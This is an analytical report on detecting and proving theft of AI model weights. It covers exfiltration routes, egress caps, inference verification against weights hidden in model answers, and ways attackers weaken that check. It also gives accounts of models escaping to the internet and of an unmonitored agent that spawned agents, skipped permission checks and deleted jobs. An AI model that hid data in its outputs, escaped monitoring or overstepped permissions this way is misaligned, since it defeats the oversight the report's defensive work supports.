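Suppose notice of a breach passes through three suppliers in turn before it reaches the lab, and each takes five days to assess the breach and one day to send a notice. The lab hears 18 days after the first alert. If a log is kept for only seven days, its entries from the day of the alert are gone 11 days before the lab hears. The first supplier could have saved them, but only by acting before the lab knew to ask.

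## Could monitoring catch model weights as they leave?

A provider's notice may reach a lab weeks late or never, so a lab that wants to know about a theft has to watch for the copying. The size of the weights makes this easier, because a thief has to move a terabyte or more to get a large model. By contrast, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give away some research ideas. But the lab can watch only the routes it has records for.

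### Five routes out of a rented cluster

| Route | Record that would show it | Who holds the record |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a checkpoint from storage through the lab's account | Data events for reads of stored files | The lab, if it switched the log on |
| Sending the weights over the network from one of the lab's machines | Flow records, with byte counts | The lab, if it collected them; the provider may have its own |
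| Sending the weights out in an inference server's answers | The log of requests and answers | The lab, if it runs the service |
| Copying a disk or memory from the host, below the hypervisor | Host and hypervisor logs; traffic on the provider's own network | The provider |
| Removing a disk from the building | Door records, cameras and equipment inventories | The provider |

A thief who downloads a checkpoint directly from the storage service never uses the lab's machines, so the download does not appear in the lab's flow records. If the thief first copies the checkpoint to one of the lab's machines and sends it out from there, both the data events and the flow records should contain traces.

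The lab might notice a missing disk on a bare-metal server, because the operating system would report a failed drive. But drives fail often, and only the provider could find out where this one went. With managed storage, the lab wouldn't notice a missing disk, because the provider's duplicates would keep the data available.

When only the provider holds the records, customers mostly have to ask for preventive measures. The Decoder reports that OpenAI has proposed isolation strong enough to protect a tenant's AI work from flaws in the provider's systems, bans on storage media in data centres, and rules for destroying data.

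Some copies of the weights are kept outside the cluster. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, said that labs sometimes still keep weights on researchers' laptops. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) also mentions backups. A thief who already has an encrypted backup needs only its key from the guarded servers, and a key is far too small to show up in a count of outgoing bytes.

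### Thirteen minutes per terabyte

One terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits. At 10 gigabits per second, a speed that a single server can easily reach, it takes

8 × 10¹² ÷ 10¹⁰ = 800 seconds,

or about 13 minutes.

| Outbound speed | Time to send 1 terabyte | Amount sent in 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 2.25 terabytes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 225 gigabytes |
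| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 22.5 gigabytes |

Compressed weights leave faster still, as Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, found.

Alerts also take time. Log entries can take about 5 minutes to arrive on AWS and 15 on CoreWeave, and then someone has to review the alert. In August 2026, OpenAI adopted a rule for alerts about its own models. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the company halts the process involved, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. If someone were stealing a one-terabyte model at 10 gigabits per second, a 30-minute rule would be too slow to stop them. At 1 gigabit per second, it would stop the transfer before a quarter of the model was gone.

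An alert depends on how unusual the transfer looks. Suppose 100 groups of inference servers each load a one-terabyte model once a day. They read 100 terabytes a day in total, so a thief who reads the checkpoint once adds one percent. A training run that saves checkpoints every hour would hide the extra terabyte even better. An alarm based on the volume of storage reads would probably miss the theft, but one based on who was reading might catch it.

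The theft is much easier to spot at the boundary between the cluster and the internet, because checkpoints normally stay inside and most of what leaves is text. A service that sends out one terabyte of answers a day averages 93 megabits per second. A theft at 10 gigabits per second would be more than 100 times that rate, and one at 1 gigabit per second would be about 11 times.

### Limits on outbound traffic

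A lab can give itself more time to catch a theft by capping how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, listed such caps first among ten security controls in its February 2026 Risk Report and said they make the theft of multi-terabyte weights "more time-consuming and detectable". It had already named them as a protection in a May 2025 report.

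The cap can't be zero, because users have to get their answers. If a lab set it at one terabyte a day, a thief sending a one-terabyte model would need the entire cap for a full day. Users would get no answers in that time, and they would complain long before the day was over. A thief who used a tenth of the cap would need ten days, and one who used a hundredth would need 100.

A cap this tight is possible only if the machines that hold the weights do nothing else that needs a fast connection. AI agents use other machines to browse the web and download software. The LessWrong forum post *but have the weights left the server* explains that the inference server only generates the model's replies.

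The lab also has to add up the traffic from all its servers. Rinberg and colleagues describe an intruder who controls 10,000 servers and takes a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. For a one-terabyte model, that is 100 megabytes per server, which might look normal for a single server. They also recommend blocking any outgoing message that doesn't answer a request, so that someone outside has to request every piece.

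A cap on the inference servers doesn't cover storage, so a thief could still download a checkpoint through the provider's storage service. To protect that path, Anthropic blocks attempts to write weights to storage outside its own perimeter, and it rejects operations on sensitive resources from unapproved networks, even when the credentials are valid. An intruder with administrator rights to a lab's account might be able to remove such restrictions, though the audit log should record the change.

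These controls don't restrict an intruder on the provider's hosts, who can use the provider's network connections instead of the customer's. A lab that uses several clouds also needs controls on each one. Claude, for example, runs on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's AI services as well as Anthropic's own.

### Replaying a sample of the answers

Even a tight cap on outgoing data has to let the model's answers through. An intruder who controls an inference server could hide the weights in ordinary-looking answers and send them out a little at a time. Simple filters for strange-looking text would miss a careful intruder. Rinberg and colleagues, including Keri Warr of Anthropic, developed a stricter check called inference verification.

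A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it calculates a probability for every possible token, and the server picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value, the seed. With the same model, request and seed, another server should pick the same tokens. The check uses this fact:

1. A gateway between the inference servers and the users logs each request, answer and seed.
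2. A separate, trusted server takes a random sample of these records, which the inference servers can't predict.
3. It runs the model over the request and the answer, and works out which token the seed should have produced at each position.
4. It scores how well the actual token fits, and reports poor fits to the security team.

The trusted server can process all the positions in the answer at once instead of generating the answer again. This typically uses the hardware three to five times as efficiently.

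Even without tampering, a server doesn't always produce the same tokens when it repeats a request. GPUs round numbers, and the order in which they add them varies with the workload, so the results can differ slightly. If two tokens are almost tied, that difference can change which one is chosen. Rinberg and colleagues sent OpenAI's 4o-mini model the same request with the same seed 1,000 times. They arranged the answers as a tree, with a branch wherever answers diverged, and about 5 percent of the points in it had more than one continuation. With a Llama model on their own machines, only 0.2 percent did. The scoring method, which Karvonen and colleagues describe in *DiFR* (2025), estimates how likely rounding alone is to explain a token.

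The sample can be small. If one percent of answers contain stolen data, a random sample of 460 answers has a 99 percent chance of including at least one that does. For the same chance of including at least 100, the lab needs a sample of about 12,460, which a busy service may send in minutes.

The check also reveals ordinary software faults, so a lab has a reason to run it even if it doesn't expect theft. When the check finds something, the lab can isolate the machine, slow the user's account or investigate. The lab could also hold back every answer until the trusted server approved it, but users would wait longer.

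### How much could still get out?

Rinberg and colleagues model the problem as a game between an attacker and a checker. A random string of *n* bits represents the weights. The attacker, who controls the inference server, sees the string and a seed and produces an answer of up to *L* tokens. The checker sees the answer and the same seed, and either flags the answer or lets it through. If the answer gets through, the attacker's accomplice outside tries to reconstruct the string. The attacker and accomplice win only if every bit is right.

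A checking rule is (α, ε)-secure if it flags an honest answer with probability at most α and no attacker can beat blind guessing by more than ε. Blind guessing succeeds with probability 1/2ⁿ.

The basic rule sets a threshold of *t* bits per token. With *B* = *L* × *t*, it lets an answer through only if an honest server would have produced that answer with probability of at least 1 ÷ 2ᴮ. Probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so at most 2ᴮ answers can pass. Choosing one of 2ᴮ answers conveys at most *B* bits, however clever the method. In terms of the game,

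ε ≤ (2ᴮ − 1) ÷ 2ⁿ.

If *t* is 0.08 bits and an answer has 500 tokens, the attacker can send at most 40 bits, or five bytes, per answer without being flagged. Sending one terabyte would take 200 billion answers.

The theorem also sets an upper limit on α, the rate of false alarms, but that limit has little practical use. With a typical vocabulary of about 2¹⁶ tokens, it falls below 100 percent only when *t* is above 16 bits, and at that threshold every possible answer could pass. The researchers therefore measured false alarms on real models.

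They used 500 requests from a public collection of conversations, with answers of up to 500 tokens, and counted how many different tokens the checker would have accepted at each position. They also labeled poorly fitting tokens "suspicious" if the model ranked them near the top and "dangerous" if it ranked them lower.

On Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, the check left an attacker less than 0.5 percent of the information that the answers could otherwise have carried. If an unchecked token can carry 16 bits, that is about 0.08 bits per token. A theft would take more than 200 times as long. For a one-terabyte model and a terabyte of outgoing traffic a day, it would take over 200 days instead of one. (The paper gives the traffic as "1000Gb", but the sum works only for gigabytes.)

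These figures are an upper limit on the leak rather than measurements of an actual theft. An attacker who doesn't want to stand out would probably leak less. But an attacker can also choose requests that leave more tokens in doubt. *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* (2026) reports that this can cut the slowdown from 200-fold to about 100-fold.

The paper gives two figures for this result's false-alarm rate, which is the share of honest tokens that the check wrongly flags as dangerous. The abstract gives a rate below 10⁻², or one in 100, while the list of contributions gives 10⁻² *percent*, or one in 10,000. The smaller figure is correct, because the paper's graphs plot the rate in percent.

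Even a false-flag rate of one in 10,000 tokens is too high for a lab to treat each flag as an alarm. If the errors are independent, about 5 percent of honest 500-token answers would contain at least one, so a lab that checked a million such answers a day would have nearly 50,000 to investigate. Rinberg and colleagues left open how to combine the scores of many tokens into a decision.

### Adding up weak evidence

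*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) offers a way to combine them. A lab wants to check after every answer, for years, but an ordinary statistical test repeated that often will eventually give a false alarm.

Their test keeps a running total of evidence, *E*, which starts at 1. After each replayed response, the lab multiplies *E* by

1 + λ(*A* − *q*).

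Here *A* is 1 if the response contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, and *q* is the share of honest responses that contain one. The number λ sets how much each response changes the evidence, and the lab must choose it before seeing the response. On honest traffic *A* averages *q*, so the factor averages 1 and *E* does not tend to grow.

A gambler who starts a fair game with one dollar and never borrows has at most a one percent chance of reaching 100 dollars, no matter how long they play. Likewise, without an attack, the chance that *E* ever reaches 1/*a* is at most *a*, so the lab can set the alarm at 1/*a* and check as often as it likes.

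Suppose one percent of honest responses contain a suspicious mismatch, an attack raises this to 2 percent, and the lab chooses *a* = 0.01, so that the alarm goes off when *E* reaches 100. With the best choice of λ, about 1.01, each response with a mismatch doubles *E* and each response without one lowers it by about one percent. The logarithm of *E* then grows on average by

0.02 × ln 2 + 0.98 × ln(0.98 ÷ 0.99) ≈ 0.0039

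per response. Since ln 100 is about 4.6, an alarm takes about 1,180 responses. If the attack raised the rate to 5 percent, it would take only about 110. A real lab doesn't know the best λ and has to estimate it from earlier responses, so it would usually need somewhat longer.

Detecting a theft of weights within 1,180 responses would be very fast, because at 0.08 bits per token and 500 tokens each, those responses could carry only about six kilobytes. If the lab replays only one answer in 100, the intruder can send 118,000 responses before the alarm, but they would still carry less than a megabyte.

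How many responses it takes to raise an alarm depends on which ones the lab counts together. Suppose the intruder controls one server in 100. If the lab runs one test on the traffic from all the servers, the attack raises the overall rate only from 1 percent to 1.01 percent, and an alarm would take roughly nine million responses. A separate test for each server would need only about 2,350 responses from the affected server, even with *a* lowered to 0.0001 to keep the total risk of a false alarm at one percent.

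In experiments by Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues, between 41 and 87 percent of honest responses contained at least one mismatch, so they didn't count every mismatch as suspicious. They also looked at how close the choice between the top two tokens had been. Rounding often explains a mismatch when those tokens were nearly tied, but rarely when the right token was well ahead. The test uses seven thresholds for the gap between the two tokens and averages the evidence across them.

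The tests covered four open-weight models and two kinds of attacker, one who could see the seed and one who couldn't. Each setting used 1,000 sequences of 250 responses drawn from a pool of 250, with the alarm set so that the chance of a false alarm was at most one percent.

| Model | Attacker without the seed: median responses before the alarm | Attacker with the seed: sequences that set off the alarm at low, middle and high leak rates |
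|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 0%, 46%, 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10 | 0%, 0%, 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 6%, 100%, 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14 | 0%, 0%, 0% |

The test caught the attacker who lacked the seed in every sequence and raised no false alarms on honest sequences. An attacker with the seed did much better, particularly on OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B, where honest servers produced more mismatches that could hide the attack.

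Rinberg and colleagues' main result also comes from Qwen3-30B-A3B, but the two findings don't conflict. The undetected attacks on that model leaked at most 0.03 bits per token, which is within the 0.08 bits that Rinberg and colleagues allowed for. At 0.03 bits per token and about four bytes of text per token, a service that produces a terabyte of answers a day would take nearly three years to leak a one-terabyte model. But a 256-bit encryption key would fit into fewer than 20 answers of 500 tokens. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that small secrets can still leak at rates this low.

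For comparison, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tried raising an alarm at the first token that the older method called dangerous. This rule never caught the attacker without the seed, and it gave false alarms on nearly every honest sequence. False alarms are expected at the older method's error rate of one in 10,000, because an honest Qwen3-30B-A3B sequence has roughly 70,000 tokens, about seven of which would be wrongly flagged on average. But the researchers chose this rule themselves, because the earlier paper hadn't proposed one.

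The one percent guarantee holds only if the lab measures *q* while it knows its servers are uncompromised. If an intruder is already there, the intruder's mismatches become part of the baseline. The requests, model, hardware and software also have to stay the same, so a lab that updates its software may need to measure *q* again. The 1,000 sequences for each setting came from the same 250 responses, so they are weak evidence of how results would vary in another deployment.

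### Who has to run the trusted server?

The lab has to run the trusted server itself, or give the job to somebody who doesn't depend on the inference servers. Whoever runs it needs the model, the seeds and a complete record of what left the inference servers. When a cloud company runs the inference servers for a lab's model, it would have to supply these records, and the lab would have to trust them.

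The trusted server holds a full copy of the weights, so an attacker could steal them from there too. But it needs to send out little more than a verdict on each answer, so the lab can cap its outbound traffic far more tightly than an inference server's. It can also be slow, run simple code and stay disconnected from the network most of the time. Rinberg and colleagues suggest using several such servers, with independent teams and separate environments.

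A breach of the provider can defeat the check. If the trusted server runs in the same cloud, an intruder who controls the hosts might change the server's results or copy the weights from it. An intruder who controls the gateway's host could send out one answer and log another. Attestation, in which hardware signs a statement about the software a machine has started, would make some of these attacks harder.

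Moving the trusted server to the lab's own building, or to a second provider, solves only part of the problem. If an intruder copies the weights directly from the first provider's hosts, the weights never pass through the model's answers, so the replay doesn't detect the theft. Rinberg and colleagues explicitly exclude physical theft and side channels, such as signals in the timing of messages.

### RAND's security levels and the labs' own reports

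How much monitoring a lab needs depends on who might try to steal its weights. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report for the research organisation RAND.

| Level | Attackers the system could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
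| SL4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions, in most of their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable of these institutions, in most of their top-priority operations |

According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, the report lists 38 ways to steal weights and estimates which attackers could carry out each one. Irregular's chief executive co-wrote the report. Rinberg and colleagues designed inference verification mainly to help labs move from security level 3 (SL3) to SL4. In 2026, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* set out a first set of requirements for AI data centres to reach the highest level, SL5.

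In its February report, Anthropic said it aimed to protect its most capable models against criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. It excluded state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten other groups with similar resources, and sophisticated insiders. That seems closest to RAND's SL3, though SL3 covers insiders more broadly.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on a security blog, says that Anthropic kept these exclusions in its next report, in August, and said no frontier developer could yet stop such attackers. Anthropic expected stopping them to get harder, partly because it was adding computing capacity from providers whose security varied. It blacked out caveats on six of its ten controls without indicating which six, so outsiders can't tell whether the outbound caps have known gaps.

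Most of what labs disclosed about monitoring in 2026 concerned their own models' behaviour. OpenAI admitted that it had not been monitoring the model that escaped before the Hugging Face breach, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Its new monitoring inspects models' output token by token and adds about 20 percent to the computing cost. This could reveal a model trying to copy weights, including its own, but not a person using a stolen key to do so.

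Anthropic's monitoring had gaps too. In one set of tests, its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and the company noticed only when it reviewed old records after the events at OpenAI. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) cites this as a reason to doubt Anthropic's argument that it would catch a model copying itself out. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes how much searching it took to find models that had reached the open internet. Anthropic said on August 31, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents. These checks run after the fact, so they could help explain a theft but might not stop one.

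Anthropic discovered another gap in its monitoring by accident. An employee whose AI use the company wasn't logging gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, also unmonitored, that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone, a sign that copying a file would not have left. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to check.

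## How do AI developers learn of theft from outsiders?

A lab that misses a theft in its own logs and gets no notice from its provider may still hear about it from someone else. Mandiant, an incident response firm that Google owns, publishes the best-known figures on how often this happens to companies in general. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) shows where the first evidence came from in the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025.

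| Source of the first evidence | All investigations | Ransomware cases |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation itself | 52% | 41% |
| An outside party | 34% | 15% |
| The attackers | 14% | 44% |

Ransomware groups have to announce themselves because they lock a company's files and demand payment, but a thief can copy weights without locking anything or revealing the theft. Ransomware made up 13 percent of Mandiant's investigations. Without those cases, the share of victims who learned of the breach from the attackers falls to about 10 percent, and the share who learned from outsiders rises to about 37 percent.

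Intruders had been inside for a median of 14 days when somebody noticed them, up from 11 days in 2024. The median was nine days when the organisation noticed first and 25 days when an outsider did. Espionage took far longer to discover, with a median of 122 days, and so did cases of North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities. After 122 days, an AWS or Azure customer with default settings would have lost its log of the first month of the intrusion.

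Some intruders stay much longer. They stayed an average of 393 days in Mandiant's cases involving BRICKSTORM, a hidden access program that intruders install on equipment that can't run ordinary security software. Kutscher (2026) warns in *M-Trends 2026* that companies that keep logs for only 90 days can't find out how such an intruder got in.

These figures cover only intrusions that somebody discovered and then hired Mandiant to investigate, so the share of all intrusions that companies catch themselves must be lower than 52 percent. Undiscovered intrusions also skew the discovery times. Half of the espionage cases in the sample took 122 days or less to discover, but if an equal number of cases never came to light, that half would be only a quarter of the total. Mandiant's clients also come from more than 16 industries, and the firm doesn't give separate figures for AI developers or for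 stolen weights.

### Three models that appeared online

The best-known leaks of model weights became known because somebody posted the files. In October 2022, the weights of an image generator made by NovelAI, a small company, began circulating on file-sharing networks days after the product launched. NovelAI announced that an intruder had broken into its code repositories on October 6. It did not say whether its staff had noticed the intruder before the files appeared.

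In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, a download link appeared on the forum 4chan, and somebody proposed adding the link to Meta's own code page. The leaker apparently had permission to hold the files, so Meta's logs would have shown only an approved download. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but many people already had one.

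In the third case, outsiders also had to work out whose model it was. On January 28, 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a language model called "miqu" to Hugging Face. People who tried it noticed that it expected prompts in the format used by Mistral, a French AI developer, and that its test scores were close to those of a Mistral model whose weights had not been released. Three days after the upload, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed, watermarked copy of an old model.

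Two of these three leaks apparently started with people who had legitimate copies. A developer that gives its weights to researchers or customers can't monitor the machines where those copies are stored, so a public posting may be its first sign of a leak. A posting is hard to miss, but by then it is too late to keep the weights private.

### The engineer who pitched his company

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, stole documents rather than weights, but his case is the best-documented example of an AI company finding an old theft after learning something new about the thief. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. Google had software that monitored and logged data transfers. To help him avoid immediate detection, Ding pasted the files' contents into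 a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those.

Google's own monitoring did catch Ding once, after he uploaded more files from China on December 2, 2023. By December 8, a Google investigator was questioning him. Ding said he wanted a record of his own work and had no plans to leave Google. He signed a statement that he had deleted everything, and did not mention the earlier uploads. Later that month, he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

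Ding resigned on December 26. Three days later, Google learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing in November as the chief executive of his own AI company. The indictment does not identify the source of this information. Google locked his laptop, searched his past network activity and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. It also found footage from the building's entrance of a colleague scanning Ding's badge on days when Ding was in China. The FBI searched his home on January 6, 2024, the day before his one-way flight to Beijing.

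Google had recorded the uploads but did not search that far back until it heard about the conference, 19 months after the first upload. The most recent of those uploads was by then 241 days old. If Google had kept its records for only 90 or even 180 days, the search would have found none of those uploads.

Measuring the volume of outgoing data would have helped little. Even at a megabyte each, 1,000 files total one gigabyte, a thousandth the size of a one-terabyte model.

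In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. In August, the judge threw out the espionage convictions, finding too little evidence that Ding had meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The judge upheld the theft convictions, sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

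The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in a ruling quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Ding had also promoted his company to investors under his own name. A more careful thief with no company to promote might have left Google with only the December uploads and a signed statement.

### Distillation leaves evidence in the developer's own logs

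A rival's model can resemble a lab's model even if nobody has stolen the weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. Labs routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A competitor can do it by sending another lab's service a huge number of requests and training on the answers, usually in breach of the terms of use. The competitor gets a model with some of the original's abilities but different weights.

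A thief with a copy of the weights never needs to contact the developer's service again, but a distiller normally has to keep sending it requests, all of which the developer can log. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

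That is only about 700 exchanges per account, which may not look suspicious. Anthropic looked for patterns across accounts, such as thousands of variations on one prompt, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. It then used internet addresses and other details of the requests to identify the labs. Some details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In some cases, other companies had seen the same activity on their own services.

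Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and none of the victims in the leaks above is known to have caught the copying as it happened. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Outsiders can't check the logs behind these accusations, and Anthropic also used the accusations to argue for limits on chip exports.

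The US National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the FBI made similar accusations in a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns (September 2026). They named the same labs and added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. They list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until September 2025. This mistake is a reason for caution about the list of models, but it doesn't refute the main accusation, which agrees with Anthropic's.

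Request logs have gaps too. The agencies say distillers spread their requests over several AI services, cloud platforms and resellers so that no single company sees the whole campaign. When a lab sells its model through a cloud company, some of the evidence may be in that company's records. The agencies therefore want developers, cloud companies and resellers to compare what they see. A rival can also buy other people's conversations with a model. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes this as harder to stop. The developer's log would then contain only the original users' requests.

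### Which thieves give themselves away

Whether outsiders ever see signs of a theft depends mostly on what the thief wants from the weights.

| Signal | Who is most likely to produce it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public posting | Hobbyists, activists, and insiders or customers' staff with a copy | The weights are already public |
| Extortion or an offer to sell | Criminals who want money | The claim may be false or exaggerated |
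| Tip from police or an intelligence agency | Spies and criminals whom a government is already watching | The agency may wait, or leave out details to protect its sources |
| Report from a security researcher | Careless thieves who reuse stolen keys or leave files exposed | Depends on where researchers happen to look |
| Rival product that behaves alike | Competitors who sell what they took | Distillation can produce the same likeness |

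Criminals are the most likely to contact the victim, but they don't always have a reason to take weights. A well-known group that hacks for money was behind the Fireworks breach, according to Greig. Such groups can use a stolen key to resell access to AI models without running a huge model themselves or finding a buyer for it.

Researchers can sometimes detect intruders with canary tokens, such as web addresses or fake credentials that alert their owner when somebody uses them. Between July and November 2026, the security company Dragos sent popular AI services about two million prompts, each containing a unique web address and fake credentials (BagheeraAltered, 2026, *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them*). Third parties opened the addresses and tried the credentials. Dragos reported evidence of breaches at providers, and of companies in AI marketplaces reading prompts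 without permission.

The trap works because nobody has a legitimate reason to use the tokens. But it detects only intruders who try them, and Dragos was testing whether prompts leaked, not weights. The customers who alerted Okta in 2023 also depended on an intruder using something stolen, and that happened on accounts they could monitor. A thief can run stolen weights on their own machines, which the developer can't monitor.

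A similar product is the hardest signal to interpret. Two models may resemble each other even if no weights were stolen, because one was distilled from the other, their developers used much of the same training data, or both started from the same open model. A resemblance is a reason to investigate, but a lab needs tests that can link a model to its source before it can accuse anyone of theft.

A government that steals weights for its own use may produce none of these signals. It can run the model in a closed data centre, for example to help its analysts or hackers, without publishing or selling anything. The lab might then learn of the theft only if another government's spies discovered it and chose to tell the lab, or if somebody involved talked. Discovery is more likely if the government gives the weights to a company that builds a public product with them.

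### Does silence mean that nothing happened?

There seems to be no public report of anyone stealing the weights of OpenAI's, Anthropic's or Google's main models. The NovelAI, Meta and Mistral cases became known because somebody put the models online, and Ding's became known because of a conference appearance. A thief who did neither might have escaped public notice, so the lack of reports doesn't show that nobody has stolen these weights.

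Suppose that thieves who intend to publish or sell model weights have stolen them from 100 labs, and states have stolen weights from another 100. If 80 percent of the thefts by publishers and sellers become public within a year, but only 5 percent of the thefts by states do, the public will know of 80 thefts by publishers and sellers and five by states. States would account for only 6 percent of the known cases, even though they committed half the thefts.

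The other 915 labs have heard nothing, but 115 of them have lost their weights. A lab in this group now has about a 13 percent chance of having been robbed, down from 20 percent. Nearly all of this drop comes from thieves who publish or sell the weights. The chance of a theft by one of them falls from 10 percent to about 2 percent, while the chance of a theft by a state is still about 10 percent. These rates are invented, but the pattern is the same whenever one kind of thief is much less likely than another to reveal the theft.

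There are two reasons to treat a lack of outside reports as stronger evidence that no theft occurred. A model loses value as better ones appear, so a thief who wants to sell it has to act within months. A large theft may also involve many people, any of whom could talk or make a mistake. Both reasons apply more to criminals than to an intelligence service, which can use the weights immediately and has experience keeping secrets.

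The thieves who are best at avoiding a lab's monitoring are probably also the most careful to hide the theft afterwards. Mandiant describes intruders who copy virtual disks at the storage layer, without touching the guest operating system or setting off its security software. Someone who can do that to a lab's inference server has probably also thought about where to run the stolen model without being noticed.

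## Can a suspect model be proved to be a copy?

Suppose a lab finds a model that behaves very much like its own. If someone stole the weights, the thief has probably changed them since. The thief may have fine-tuned the model (trained it further on new examples), quantised it (stored its numbers less precisely to save memory), pruned parts of it, or merged it with another model. The lab needs a model fingerprint, a measurable property that survives such changes and that an unrelated model is unlikely to share.

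Which test the lab can use depends on its access to the suspect model. If the model's weights are on a public website, or a court orders its developer to hand them over, the lab can compare them directly with its own. If the model runs behind a chat service, the lab can only send it questions.

Several of the tests produce a p-value, the probability that an unrelated model would match the original at least this closely by chance. This is not the probability that the suspect model isn't a copy, which also depends on the other evidence.

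### Comparing the weights

The layers of a language model contain thousands of hidden units, each with its own row of weights. Before training, the developer's software fills these rows with random numbers. If two developers train separately, unit 17 in one model has no particular connection to unit 17 in the other. Fine-tuning changes the numbers but normally leaves each unit in its place, so each unit in a fine-tuned copy still corresponds to the unit with the same number in the original.

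Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turned this into a test:

1. Take the same layer from both models and measure how similar each unit in one is to each unit in the other.
2. Pair the units one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. Check whether the paired units are in the same positions, using Spearman's rank correlation.

With *h* units in the layer, and *dᵢ* the distance between unit *i*'s position and its partner's, the correlation is

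*r* = 1 − 6Σ*dᵢ*² ÷ (*h*(*h*² − 1)).

*r* is 1 if every unit pairs with its own counterpart, and close to zero if the models are unrelated. A layer of Llama 3.1-8B, one of Meta's open-weight models, has 14,336 of these units. With that many, *r* would rarely exceed 0.03 by chance. A standard formula converts *r* into a p-value, and the test combines the p-values from all the layers.

The p-value is valid whatever data the two developers used. Only the lab's own training has to meet the test's assumptions, chiefly that it treated all the hidden units alike, so the lab doesn't have to trust the suspect's developer.

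Zhu and colleagues tried the test on 21 public models with the same architecture, which form 210 pairs. It identified all 69 related pairs, with very small p-values. The models included Llemma, a fine-tuned version of CodeLlama, which Meta built from Llama 2. The two rounds of training after Llama 2 covered 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Llama 2 itself was trained on. Comparing the models' outputs worked much worse. By that measure, CodeLlama was less similar to Llama 2 than some unrelated models were.

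A thief can defeat the simple test by rearranging the hidden units, which doesn't change the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues built a second version to handle this. Each of these units has two sets of weights that have to be rearranged together, so the test matches units between the two models once with each set and checks whether the two matchings agree. This version also works on models with different architectures. It still detected a copy after the researchers replaced any one of the copy's 32 blocks of hidden units and retrained that block from scratch.

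The second version's score isn't an exact p-value, although it behaved like one on the 141 unrelated pairs. The researchers also separately trained two models on the same data from different random starts. One of the four scores was 0.027, which would count as a match under the 5 percent threshold common in science, but a lab would want far stronger evidence before accusing anyone.

*Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) presents a newer test that compares the tables of numbers models use to represent tokens. On a public benchmark, with false alarms limited to one percent, the test detected every related model, while four older methods detected between 37 and 99 percent. Adding random noise to the table ruined the model before it hid the match. When the noise was as large as the typical weight, a small Qwen model's score on a multiple-choice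 exam fell from 50 percent to 27 percent, barely better than guessing, but the match was still almost perfect.

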